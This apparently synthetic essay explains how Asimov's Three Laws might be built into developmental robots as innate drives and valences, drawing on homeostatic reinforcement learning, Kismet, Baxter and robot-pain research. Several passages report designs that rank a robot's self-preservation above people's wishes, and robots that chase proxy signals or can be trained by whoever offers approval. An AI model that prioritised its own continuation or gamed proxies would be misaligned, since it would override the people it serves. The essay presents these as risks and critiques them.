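# Building Asimov's Three Laws into developmental robots as innate drives, and the limits of the approach

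## Asimov's Three Laws and robots that learn like children

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for the robots in his stories. Researchers in developmental robotics build robots that start with few abilities and acquire the rest from experience and from people, much as infants do. Such a robot needs some built-in preferences, or it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. A designer might try to include the Three Laws among them.

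### The laws and their origin

All three laws first appeared together in the short story "Runaround", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* dates to the March 1942 issue of the magazine *Astounding*. (The First Law had turned up by itself ten months earlier, in "Liar!".) Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer in trouble on Mercury count them off on his fingers. Slightly condensed, they are:

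1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm "through inaction".
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The exceptions in the laws rank avoiding harm to people above obedience, and obedience above self-protection. A robot must therefore walk into a furnace on command but refuse an order to push a person in. The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, also requires robots to prevent harm, so a robot that stands by while someone drowns has broken it. Asimov traced the clause to a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough about people who refrain from killing but see no need to make an effort to keep anyone alive. He credited the laws as a whole to his editor, John W. Campbell, after a conversation in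 December 1940, but Campbell said Asimov already had them in mind and only needed to state them.

Asimov was reacting against a stock plot in which the robot destroys its maker. Waldrop (1987), in *A Question of Responsibility*, quotes him insisting that his robots were machines designed by engineers and followed rational lines present in their brains "from the moment of construction". The engineer in "Runaround" likewise describes the laws as "built most deeply into a robot's positronic brain", which is the hardware Asimov imagined for his robots.

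His account of how they work there is mechanical. When a robot walks toward danger, the Third Law sets up a "potential" that turns it back. If a person has ordered it to go on, the Second Law sets up a higher counterpotential, and the robot goes on. The plot depends on a case where the two potentials balance. The robot never looks up a text and reasons about its meaning. Characters in later stories remark that the familiar wording is only a human rendering of mathematics inside the brain. Asimov wasn't consistent about how essential the laws were to that brain. In the early stories they are safeguards that engineers add, and later on no one can design a working brain without them. Either way, the fictional laws are closer to built-in urges than to a legal code.

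Some forty years later, Asimov played down the invention. In COMPUTE!'s *Guest Commentary* (1981), a column in a home-computer magazine, he called the laws obvious and argued that they apply to every tool people use. He named the three requirements safety, effectiveness and durability. A knife, for example, has a handle to protect the user's fingers, an edge as sharp as safety allows, and a material tough enough not to snap, provided the toughness doesn't interfere with safety or effectiveness. He also saw the three requirements in the Constitution of the United States and in sensible attitudes to diet and exercise.

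Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the list as safety, compliance and robustness. "Compliance" is narrower than "effectiveness", since a sharp knife is effective without obeying anyone, but it is the more natural reading for a machine that takes orders.

The comparison with tools helps explain why most people find the laws reasonable, but it is much less useful for building a robot. A knife's handle protects fingers without detecting them, whereas a robot that chooses its own movements has to sense the person and anticipate what its movements will do. The inaction clause also has no counterpart in the knife, since nobody expects a knife to help someone in danger. The comparison therefore supports the ban on injuring people, and probably obedience and self-protection, but not a duty to rescue.

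### Robots that develop

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that researchers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it, rather than write one that simulates an adult's. He hoped to find "so little mechanism in the child brain" that programming it would be easy. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, presents developmental robotics as the field that took up this suggestion. Nguyen quotes Cangelosi and Schlesinger, who define it as an interdisciplinary approach in which artificial agents acquire behavior and cognition autonomously, on principles that researchers observe in children. The robot learns partly by trial and error with its body and surroundings, and partly from teachers who demonstrate, correct and simplify.

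Lungarella and Metta explain in *Beyond Gazing, Pointing, and Reaching* that some researchers in the field look to infants for ideas on building better robots, while others use robots to test theories about infants. One project in their survey, a humanoid by Metta and Fitzpatrick, started from a minimal set of assumptions and poked and prodded objects to find out how each one behaves. It learned, for example, that a toy car rolls along if pushed the right way, while a bottle tends to roll sideways.

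An engineer who sets up a robot arm to weld car doors knows the task in advance and can write down, or train in, what the arm should do. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case, a robot that keeps acquiring knowledge and skills with no assigned task. To treat this mathematically, the paper divides the robot's life into two phases. The robot first explores by itself, then faces tasks drawn at random from all those a user might set in that environment. Its average performance on these tasks measures how good its exploration was. A designer who doesn't know the tasks can't write a safe procedure for each one, so anything meant to hold across all of them has to be specified at a more general level.

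There is still a lot for the designer to settle before the robot learns anything:

- The body, meaning the sensors, the motors and therefore the range of possible interactions with the world. Even a restriction on the body can matter. When Lungarella and Berthouze let a small humanoid learn to swing like a pendulum, using two of its joints from the start made the swinging less robust than releasing them progressively.
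- Reflexes. Metta and colleagues concluded from work on reaching that reflexes can speed up learning and make the space of possible movements much simpler to explore.
- The learning mechanisms, which determine what experience can change.
- The motivational system, the part of the architecture that determines what the robot seeks and avoids.

If the Three Laws go in as preferences, they belong to the last of these. A household robot can illustrate its vocabulary. The robot's battery charge is an essential variable, a quantity it must keep near a set value. If the set value is 80% and the charge has fallen to 30%, the gap is a drive, which pushes the robot toward its charger much as hunger pushes a person toward the kitchen.

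A valence is simpler. It is a number that the designer assigns to an interaction or stimulus to represent how attractive or aversive it is. Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, call these numbers "proclivity values" and use "drive" loosely for the tendencies that result. If moving forward has a positive value and turning a negative one, their agent tends to go forward and turns only when that leads to more forward movement or avoids something worse, such as bumping into a wall. If turning has a positive value instead, the agent learns to spin in place, though the designer programmed neither behavior directly.

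A learning robot uses a reward signal to learn which actions to repeat. When the household robot reaches its charger and the gap closes, a reward makes it more likely to take the same route next time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as Lungarella and Metta point out, the environment supplies this signal. In the "value-based" learning of many developmental robots, the robot's own value system produces it. The designer can therefore build the Three Laws into the value system, the internal machinery that makes some experiences good and others bad.

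A designer has a reason to build the Three Laws into a robot that explores out of curiosity alone. Baldassarre and colleagues warn that such a robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects while handling them, or enter a forbidden room. They propose that the designer hardwire "needs", such as keeping the battery charged, and that the robot learn "missions", such as sorting fruit into containers, from its users. They also mention "do not hurt humans", which is very nearly the First Law, as something a designer might want from a robot whatever its use. But they place the general problem of aligning robots with human values outside the scope of their paper, so they suggest where such a rule could go without providing evidence that it works there.

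### Three places to put a law

Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a pan of hot oil when a toddler runs across its path. The First Law's effect depends on where in the robot the designer put it.

The First Law could be a sentence that the robot reasons about. To protect a toddler from hot oil, the robot would then have to recognize the toddler as a human being, predict that the oil may spill, classify a burn as harm, and conclude that it must stop or swerve. This approach is general, since the same sentence also covers scissors and staircases, but its weakness is that every step requires the robot to connect a word to its sensor data.

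The Three Laws could be enforced by a separate module, an ethical layer, that predicts the results of possible actions and overrides the robot's controller when an action would break a rule. The designer leaves the controller as it is, and it can keep learning freely because safety doesn't depend on its preferences. A kill switch is a similar but much cruder safeguard. Salge and Polani object that shutting a robot down can itself cause harm, for instance when the robot is performing a vital function or when safety requires it to act. A robot shut down while holding hot oil could spill it on someone.

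The First Law could instead be a preference that the robot has from the start. The robot then needs no concept of harm, only a strong built-in aversion to some measurable signal that tends to accompany harm, such as a cry or contact above a certain force. With experience, it learns that moving fast near children leads to that signal, and it slows down. The signal is a proxy for what the designer cares about, so the robot can avoid harm only as reliably as the signal tracks it.

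A law in this form may also change as the robot learns. The survey *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics* (2023) says that innate value is usually modeled as a prior, a set of starting weights on actions, and argues that a robot's value system must remain plastic enough to absorb feedback. Sporns and Alexander, in a robot experiment that Lungarella and Metta summarize, went further and let value signals change the responses of the value system itself. This may help learning, but it is an odd property for a First Law. A designer can instead hold the valences constant and let the robot learn only what to do about them, as Georgeon and Sakellariou do.

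A designer could combine these arrangements. Asimov's robots arguably do, because they take orders in English, while each law influences them through a potential in the brain.

### Why a built-in preference appealed

Many developmental robots cannot be given a law as a sentence. Georgeon and Sakellariou describe an early experiment in which the agent had six choices (try to move forward, turn left or right, or touch in front, to the left or to the right) and received a single bit in return. Such an agent has no way to represent a statement about human beings. They also object to logical rules in principle, because a rule about what to do on receiving some input presupposes that the designer has already decided what the input means, and their agents are supposed to find that out for themselves. A preference over interactions can be built in without deciding this, and it operates from the robot's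 first movement, well before the robot has any words.

Discussing the Three Laws in 2017, Salge and Polani wrote that robots understood little of rules stated in natural language. A robot also perceives the world so differently from a person that even a common concept like "harm" doesn't correspond in any obvious way to what it senses. If both problems were solved, people would still disagree about what the words cover, as they do in court over what counts as harm. The Second Law is the most demanding in this respect, because it requires the robot to interpret any order. Salge and Polani propose empowerment instead, a measure of how much an agent's possible actions can affect what it or another agent will later sense. A robot can use this measure without any language. They caution that it isn't a complete account of ethical behavior.

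A robot without language can still interpret a person's tone of voice as positive or negative. Breazeal and Aryananda built one that recognized the emotional intent behind a caregiver's speech from cues typical of how adults talk to infants, without understanding the words.

Part of this argument is out of date. A robot with a modern language model can parse the First Law and discuss hard cases, so a failure to understand the law is no longer much of a reason to prefer an innate drive. Connecting the law to the robot's body remains a harder problem. A robot can know what "injure" means without knowing how hard its gripper may close on a child's wrist, and someone still has to supply that limit or give the robot a way to learn it.

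## How innate drives and valences steer a learning robot

A built-in preference affects what a robot does now and determines which experiences it learns to repeat. The design with the clearest mathematics copies how animals regulate hunger and body temperature.

### The homeostatic loop

Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature or blood sugar within narrow bounds. In the household robot, with its battery charge as the essential variable, one turn of the loop goes like this:

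1. The robot reads the charge from a sensor.
2. It compares the reading with the set value.
3. It converts the gap into a drive, a number that is zero at the set value and grows as the gap widens.
4. It chooses a behavior. A large energy drive favors going to the charger over vacuuming, though other drives compete for the same wheels.
5. The behavior changes the charge, or fails to if someone has unplugged the charger.
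6. The robot compares the drive before and after. The drop is the reward it learns from.

A thermostat performs the first five steps but doesn't learn. The sixth step lets the robot learn for itself that the charger in the kitchen works and the one in the hall doesn't.

Romero, Bellas and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots*, explain that for each need, the designer still has to pick a sensor that measures how far the robot is from satisfying it, and a function that turns the measurement into a drive. In one of their examples, a drive against damage, the sensor measures the electric current in a motor. Abnormal values count as "pain", and the drive rises with the current and levels off at 1. The robot has to discover what in its surroundings raises or lowers the drive.

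### Reward as a drop in drive

The usual formula comes from a theory of animal behavior. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the drive as

D(H) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of one essential variable, hᵢ* is its set value, and H is the internal state as a whole. The sum runs over all the essential variables, and the designer chooses n and m. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, the reward is the resulting drop in drive:

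r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the battery is the only essential variable, its set value is 1 (fully charged), n is 2 and m is 1. The drive is then (1 − charge)². Charging from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the drive from 0.36 to 0.16, which gives the robot a reward of 0.20. Charging from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers it from 0.04 to 0, which gives a reward of only 0.04. The robot gets five times the reward for the same amount of electricity, so it has a much stronger reason to stop vacuuming and recharge at 0.4 than at 0.8. Letting the charge fall from 0.6 to 0.4 gives it a reward of −0.20.

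Going past the set value also brings a penalty. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of an organism that eats when it is already full. The food moves it away from its optimum, so the reward is negative. Unlike an ordinary score, such a drive has the advantage of giving a robot no incentive to keep accumulating anything.

The choice of m matters when there are several essential variables. If m is 1, each need adds its own term and doesn't affect the rewards for the others. If n is larger than m and m is larger than 1, a big gap in one need reduces the reward for satisfying another. Keramati and Gutkin wanted this property because animals show it. Hunger, for instance, inhibits sexual behavior. Setting n to 4 and m to 2 leaves the battery example unchanged if every other variable is at its set value. But if the motor temperature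 is also 0.6 away from its set value, charging from 0.4 to 0.6 earns about 0.12 instead of 0.20. A designer who gave a robot a drive to keep people safe would need to check that a nearly empty battery couldn't shrink the reward for doing so.

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that collecting these rewards and staying near the set values are the same objective, provided the agent discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later and so on, the discounted rewards add up to

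D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The robot can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing its discounted future drive, which is the sum in the second bracket. Without discounting, the result fails because every rise in drive cancels against a later fall. A robot that started and ended the day at a charge of 0.8 would then earn zero in total, whether it stayed near 0.8 or ran down to 0.05 in between.

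This is a stronger guarantee than most reward schemes offer, but it covers only the variables in the formula. It also assumes that the robot correctly estimates how much an outcome will reduce the drive. Animals make that estimate from taste and smell, well before digestion, and they can get it wrong. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals readily learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. A robot that relies on a proxy could likewise overvalue outcomes that don't reduce its drive and undervalue outcomes that do.

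The same theory explains behavior that begins before a need arises. In one experiment, ethanol injections lowered rats' body temperature. When a cue preceded each injection, the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with simulated agents. The household robot could learn to charge before a long job by the same mechanism.

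A robot that learns from a drive makes mistakes, and some mistakes are fatal. Keramati and Gutkin tested how far a simulated agent strays while learning. The agent knew nothing at first, started 30 units from its set value, and could move one unit up or down per trial. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from that value. Among 100,000 such agents, each running for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units. An agent that picks directions at random is unlikely to go the same way many times in a row, and each outward step brings a punishment that makes the next one less likely. This result is reassuring for a battery, which drains gradually and can be recharged, but much less so for a robot arm near a child, where the first bad movement may do permanent damage.

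### Kismet and its caregivers

Kismet, a robot head at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows drives at work on a physical machine. It has cameras for eyes, and it can move its eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. Breazeal and Scassellati, in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*, gave it three drives:

- The social drive calls for a face. Without one, the robot becomes "lonely" and looks sad. A face that moves too much or comes too close overwhelms it, and it shows disgust and then anger.
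- The stimulation drive calls for something other than a face that moves gently. Too little makes the robot "bored", and it looks sad. Too much makes it "confused", and it looks afraid.
- The fatigue drive builds up while the robot is awake, and sleep brings it down. If someone keeps playing with a tired Kismet, it gets angry.

Each of Kismet's drives runs from −2000 (overwhelmed) to +2000 (understimulated), with a comfortable range in the middle. A drive left alone grows over time and activates a matching behavior, which pushes the drive back once the behavior is under way. Kismet can sleep without help, but it can't socialize without a person or play without something to watch. It therefore depends on a caregiver, and it uses expressions to show the caregiver what to do.

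In one run, the experimenter waved a hand in front of a bored Kismet. Small waves brought the stimulation drive into the comfortable range, and the robot's expression changed from sadness to interest. Larger waves then pushed the drive toward the overwhelmed end, and the robot's fear reached 1500 on a scale that ends at 2000. The experimenter stopped until the fear subside​d, then resumed with gentler waves, and the look of interest returned. It disappeared after the waving stopped for good. In a similar run with a human face, the experimenter swayed back and forth until the robot looked disgusted and angry, then turned away to let it recover.

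In these runs, a person completed the feedback loop by easing off in response to the robot's expressions, which matters for any plan to have people raise a robot. But the runs are weak evidence about caregivers in general, because that person was the experimenter, who knew what each expression was for. Breazeal's *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* describes an earlier version that was even less like caregiving, since a person supplied the robot's input by moving sliders on a screen. The robot didn't learn anything in either set of experiments. Its drives selected its behavior and expressions, and Breazeal left learning for later work.

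Another run used a plush cow. Kismet's face detector looks for a pattern of light and dark regions, such as eyes darker than the skin around them, and the cow's face fits the pattern. The toy relieved the robot's loneliness just as a person would, and it provoked the same disgust when the experimenter swung it about. The detector also missed 14 of the 48 real faces in a standard set of photographs, although Breazeal and Scassellati report that it did much better on live video. Confusing a person with a toy is harmless in a robot head with a social drive, but the same error in a drive meant to protect people could leave someone unprotected.

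As a last resort, if the caregiver doesn't respond and a drive reaches its extreme, Kismet goes to sleep, similar to what infants do in extreme distress. Sleep returns every drive to normal even though nothing in the room has changed, which can become a serious problem when a drive represents someone else's welfare.

### Drives that change with experience

Kismet's comfortable ranges do not change after its designers set them. At the University of Hertfordshire, John Lones, Matthew Lewis and Lola Cañamero tried a more flexible design, a wheeled robot with simulated hormones. The robot's sensitivity to each hormone changes with that hormone's concentration over time, so its past affects how strongly it later reacts to the same shortage. When they tested it in six environments, it developed different behaviors suited to each.

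This kind of adaptation makes sense for energy, since a robot in a room with few chargers should start looking for one earlier. But if a robot's aversion to crying adjusted to its surroundings, the robot might become less responsive in a noisy nursery, where it should be most careful.

### Valences on interactions

Drives need an internal quantity to regulate. Olivier Georgeon's approach, interactional motivation, has no such quantity and instead attaches fixed valences to interactions. *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, a lesson in the IDEAL Course, an online course on developmental learning, contrasts this approach with ordinary reinforcement learning. To make an agent seek food in the ordinary way, the designer writes a reward r(s) that is positive in states of the world where the agent has reached food, so the designer must decide in advance what food is. In Georgeon's scheme,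 the designer gives a positive valence v(i) to the interaction of biting something and tasting good food, and the agent has to discover what in the world produces that taste.

*Artificial Interactionism* (2022) sets out a formal version. At each step, the agent selects an interaction to carry out, then registers the one that actually took place, which may differ. It stores pairs of successive interactions, and later pairs of pairs. When the start of a stored sequence recurs, the agent considers the rest of it as a possible next move.

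In an invented example, a robot lives among plums and stones. It gets +10 for biting and tasting good food, −5 for biting without a good taste, −1 for moving on, and 0 for touching anything.

| Step | Intended | What happens | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touch something soft | Touches something hard | 0 |
| 2 | Bite, good taste | Bites, no good taste | −5 |
| 3 | Move on | Moves on | −1 |
| 4 | Touch something soft | Touches something soft | 0 |
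| 5 | Bite, good taste | Bites, good taste | +10 |
| 6 | Move on | Moves on | −1 |
| 7 | Touch something soft | Touches something hard | 0 |
| 8 | Move on | Moves on | −1 |

The robot bites the first stone and loses 6 points before it gets away. By step 7 it has stored the sequence "touch something hard, bite, no good taste". When it touches something hard again, it recalls that sequence and moves on, because moving on scores −1 and biting scores −5. The robot now treats anything soft as food, including a ripe tomato, though nobody had to define a plum for it. It would also mistake a rubber ball for food until it found another interaction that distinguishes balls from fruit. Because hands are soft too, it would probably bite at least one person's hand.

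The valences also stay the same however much the robot has eaten, so the tenth plum is worth as much as the first. A hunger drive would have fallen to zero long before then. A drive is therefore better for making a robot stop at some point, though a designer may prefer a valence for an aversion that should never wear off.

The designer still controls which interactions exist, and this limits what the robot can discover. The IDEAL Course's *Radical interactionist robot* describes a small wheeled robot that learned to get around inside a box. The robot could only bump into objects, so any object put in the box would have been a wall to it. By the same reasoning, a person would have been one too. The lesson compares such a robot to an animal with "predefined tastes and drives", which people must train if they want it to do a particular job.

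### Curiosity and competence

A robot that has never found a charger gets no reward for almost anything it does, so a drive to recharge doesn't help it find one. Designers therefore add drives that reward exploration itself. Romero and colleagues call these cognitive drives, to distinguish them from the operational drives that represent the robot's purpose. They divide cognitive drives into two kinds: novelty, which makes a situation attractive until the robot has visited it once, and effectance, a form of competence, which makes a situation attractive as long as the robot can't reliably bring it about.

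They tried both on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot that sat at a table with two blocks, a button and a box. Novelty kept the arm moving until it happened to hit an orange block. The robot hadn't predicted that the block would move, so the effectance drive rose and moving the block became a temporary goal. The robot practiced until it could do this consistently. The goal then lost its attraction and novelty took over again, until a green block came between the gripper's pads and set off a built-in closing reflex. The robot learned to grasp in the same way, though nobody had given it pushing or grasping as a task.

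Different motives for exploring can make the same robot behave differently. Kathryn Merrick compared four value systems on a Lego Mindstorms robot, including ones based on novelty, interest and competence, and found that they led it to explore in different ways. In Georgeon's architecture, a small change in how the agent selects interactions is enough to change its apparent motive. According to *Artificial Interactionism*, an agent that selects interactions by valence appears to seek pleasure, while one that selects those it has rarely tried in the current context appears curious.

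Researchers disagree about how curiosity relates to homeostatic drives. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) classes curiosity, novelty bonuses and empowerment as externally computed signals, in contrast to rewards grounded in variables the robot depends on to keep running. Romero and colleagues treat novelty as a drive like any other, which the robot computes from measurements of its own learning. Yoshida and colleagues see curiosity and homeostatic drives as complementary, with curiosity helping an agent find the things that satisfy its needs.

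An energy drive stops when the battery is full, but curiosity persists because there is always something new to try. A robot whose other drives are all satisfied will therefore explore.

### Needs, missions and purposes

Most recent work on this problem asks how to make a freely exploring robot useful to particular people. Much of it comes from PILLAR-Robots (Purposeful Intrinsically-motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots), an EU-funded project. Baldassarre and colleagues defined its main terms. A purpose is what designers or users want from the robot. A desire is the robot's internal representation of that purpose, independent of any particular environment. A goal is a specific state the robot tries to reach in its current environment. Problems can arise when a desire misrepresents the purpose, when the robot fails to connect the purpose to suitable goals, or when several desires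 compete.

Romero and colleagues had already encountered competing desires in a second experiment with Baxter. The robot had to assemble parts, keep the room bright enough for its cameras, and satisfy any person who came by. It measured satisfaction with a camera that recognized a thumbs-up. One person wanted to inspect the finished parts and another wanted a basket filled. Nobody had programmed these preferences into the robot, so it relied on what it had learned about each person.

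The researchers tried seven weightings of the three drives. When assembly outweighed human satisfaction, the robot kept assembling and ignored the people next to it. When assembly outweighed lighting, the room went dark and the robot finished only two pieces. Only the order of the weights mattered. The researchers preferred to rank lighting first, human satisfaction second and assembly third, so the robot would stop serving a person to switch on a lamp. This ranking puts the robot's own functioning above people's wishes, the reverse of what Asimov's laws require.

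Someone still has to write a drive for each new purpose, which few users could do. A 2025 project paper, *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, addresses part of this problem with a language model. A user states a purpose aloud, the model identifies the relevant objects in view, and the robot concentrates its exploration on them.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, went further and had language models write the drives. Built-in needs and user-given missions both take the form of drives. One language model questions the user until the user agrees that the model has understood the purpose. A second splits the purpose into weighted missions, and a third writes a formula for each mission. For "put the red apple on the right side of the table", the third model produced max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position from left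 to right. The formula is zero once the apple is in the right half, regardless of how it got there.

The tests used 45 vague instructions for three tasks. Asking the user questions helped most. Without questions, the models' descriptions of the task stayed noticeably further from what the user meant. Showing the system a picture of the intended result mainly shortened the dialogue, from an average of 4.5 rounds to 3. An expert judged the drive formulas mostly valid for the two simpler tasks, but 6 of the 15 sets for stacking cylinders by size failed. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues traced the failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the dialogue. They also found that repeated runs on an ambiguous description produced different formulas, which makes such variation a useful warning sign. In a final test, a robot had to put a cylinder in a box and press a button whenever the cylinder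 was out of reach. With the generated drives, it consistently succeeded in three or four steps.

A language model can therefore turn a sentence into a drive, at least for tasks about apples and cylinders, whose positions the robot can measure directly. The robot has no comparable measurement for the rule "Do not let a person come to harm."

Researchers close to the project, again including Duro, doubt that any choice of drives or values could be entirely right. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that fully aligning open-ended learning robots is impossible in both theory and practice. No one has undisputed authority to choose the values, and people's values change. A short list leaves too much to interpretation, a long one contains conflicts, and engineers may be unable to encode the values in full. The group compares such a robot to a playground,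 where the designer can't prevent children from falling and so limits the height of the fall and softens the ground. Any remaining risk should be limited and justifiable to the public, and people must be able to reassess it as circumstances change.

Innate drives make the last condition hard to meet, because a drive that resists change also preserves its designer's mistakes. Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing robots in stages, testing them in public settings before allowing them into private homes, so that people can stop or correct them along the way. The makers of a robot with innate drives would need a way to revise those drives after it has left the laboratory.

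## Turning each law into a drive

To build in a law as a drive or a valence, a designer must choose a quantity the robot can measure, a sensor to measure it, and either a set value for the drive or a number for the valence. The robot must be able to detect that quantity before it has learned anything, or the preference can't guide it from the start. The Third Law is the easiest to translate because most of what it concerns happens in the robot's own body. The Second Law involves people, and the First Law involves people and everything that might hurt them.

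### Self-protection

Like battery charge, temperature can be an essential variable, with a thermometer on each motor and a safe operating temperature as the set value. The robot can measure strain from the current in its motors or the pressure on its skin. Damage is harder to detect because a broken part often can't report that it has broken. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an electronic skin that addresses this problem. According to TechSpot, each sensor in the skin regularly sends a pulse to show that it is still working. If the pulses stop, the system marks that patch as damaged or disconnected, and someone can replace the module. A designer could therefore define damage as the number of sensors that have stopped sending pulses and set its target at zero.

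The same skin has a preset pain threshold. When pressure exceeded it in a test, the robot arm recoiled without waiting for a central controller. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, had already designed a more graded response. They started from a mathematical model of skin, 2 cm thick, with three layers of artificial nerve cells. The deeper an object presses in, the more cells fire. The model also registers the object's speed, the stress it causes and any repeated contact, since repetition affects pain in people too. The controller sorts the result into four classes:

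- No pain, which includes soft touches. The robot treats the contact as a disturbance and holds its position.
- Light pain. The robot retracts smoothly and returns when the contact is over.
- Moderate pain. It retracts faster and farther before it returns.
- Severe pain, which means possible damage. The robot only supports its own weight and damps its movements, so that it doesn't make things worse.

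Kuehn and Haddadin tried these reflexes on a KUKA robot arm, in simulated collisions and in real ones with a touch sensor at the end of the arm. Engineers have built similar reflexes for heat. TUM Institute for Advanced Study's *Neuromorphic tactile intelligence in robotics and prosthetics* describes a humanoid that makes graded withdrawal movements when something is harmfully hot. The simpler arm in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* makes a preset movement once the voltage from its heat sensor passes a threshold.

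With only a reflex, a robot arm that recoils from a hot stove today will touch it again tomorrow and recoil again. To make the robot stay away from the stove, the designer also has to feed the pain signal into the drive, so that a burn brings a negative reward and the robot learns what led to the burn.

Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, sketches a robot pain system modeled on the human one, in which one branch registers where and how strong a pain is and another makes it unpleasant and motivates a response. The robot would store what it saw when something hurt it and learn to relieve pain by avoiding the cause or rubbing the spot. Rubbing helps people because ordinary touch signals weaken pain signals in the spinal cord. The existing hardware is much more modest. Asada's group made a soft sensor from a magnetic disk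 in silicone and four small coils, and it can easily distinguish a rub from a hammer blow by the shape of the signal. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* reports that the group also connected touch-sensitive skin to Affetto, a robot child's head that can signal emotions.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio go further and propose making self-preservation the goal behind all of a robot's other goals. The robot would regulate its internal states as living things do, and they suggest that such a machine might have an equivalent of feelings. Its body would have to be vulnerable for this to work, so they favor soft materials with sensors inside. A soft robot could detect a cut in its skin that threatened the parts underneath and then start a repair.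 The paper does not report a working robot.

Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* points out that this nearly reverses Asimov's order, in which robots protect themselves only after they have protected and obeyed people. Man and Damasio's safeguard is empathy. They offer two rules of their own, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and expect an "obligatory link" between the robot's feelings and other people's to make it behave ethically. Tom Siegfried, who wrote the article, found that a bit optimistic. There is also some tension between Man and Damasio's wish for the robot's values to be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed" and the need for someone to design the obligatory link.

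Even a complete set of bodily drives would not fully implement the Third Law, which requires the robot to protect its existence. A robot at the top of a staircase may have normal readings for every bodily variable, so it would learn about the edge by falling over it unless the designer added a sensor for drops. The bodily variables also wouldn't register a thief carrying the robot away.

### Obedience

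No quantity in a robot's body runs low when it ignores an order, so the designer has to invent one. An obvious choice is to assign a positive valence, say +10, to carrying out a recognized order. The designer could also use a drive whose variable is the number of outstanding orders and whose set value is zero. Each new order raises the variable, and completing the order lowers it again.

A robot with an innate drive to obey has to recognize from the start that a sound is an order, that the speaker is addressing it, and when it has carried the order out. A camera can check the cup's position after "put the cup on the table", but "keep an eye on the baby" has no such finishing point. A language model can now do much of the interpreting, but the robot then starts with an enormous amount of knowledge that it didn't acquire through its own development.

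Alternatively, the designer could put the valence on approval, such as a smile, a warm tone of voice or a thumbs-up. The crudest version is the "reward button" in the IDEAL Course, which an experimenter can press to train a robot. Approval is much easier to recognize than orders. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, extend the idea to expected approval. In their model, pride is the expectation of praise and shame the expectation of blame, so a robot could take people's reactions into account before it acts. They point out that people can feel ashamed of something they didn't do. A robot with such a drive might likewise learn from undeserved blame.

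A robot driven to obey can behave differently from one driven to please. Suppose a parent tells the robot to wake a teenager at seven every morning, and the teenager swears at it each time. A robot that values carrying out orders will wake the teenager again the next day. A robot that values approval may learn to let the teenager sleep if the parent is rarely around to praise it. But the approval-seeking robot might also notice that guests look cold and close a window, which the obedient robot wouldn't do until told. The Second Law is about orders, so approval is only a proxy for what the law requires, though approval is probably the easier place to start with a developmental robot.

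Asimov's Second Law covers orders from any human being, so a burglar's orders count as much as the owner's. Baldassarre and colleagues allow for several designers and users in their mathematics, each with their own purposes, but they list choosing between competing desires among the problems still to solve. A designer could make the valence depend on the speaker, with +10 for an owner's order, +3 for a guest's and 0 for a stranger's. But the designer doesn't know who will buy the robot, so the robot has to learn its owners' faces or voices after delivery, and this part of the Second Law can't be fully innate. Ignoring strangers altogether would also be a mistake, because a robot about to roll over a stranger's foot should stop when the stranger shouts.

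If the robot has a drive for approval, the wrong person can influence it without giving an order, because anyone who spends time with it and smiles at the right moments is training it.

### Harm

No sensor measures harm, so a designer has to rely on proxies such as signs of distress, the force of a contact, or a person's distance from something dangerous.

Balkenius and colleagues use distress as a sign of harm. In their basic example, a robot watches one person hit another, who cries out or looks hurt. They want the robot to recognize the harm, work out who caused it and step in. A simple start would be to assign a valence of −100 to any cry of pain, which the robot would need a built-in detector to recognize.

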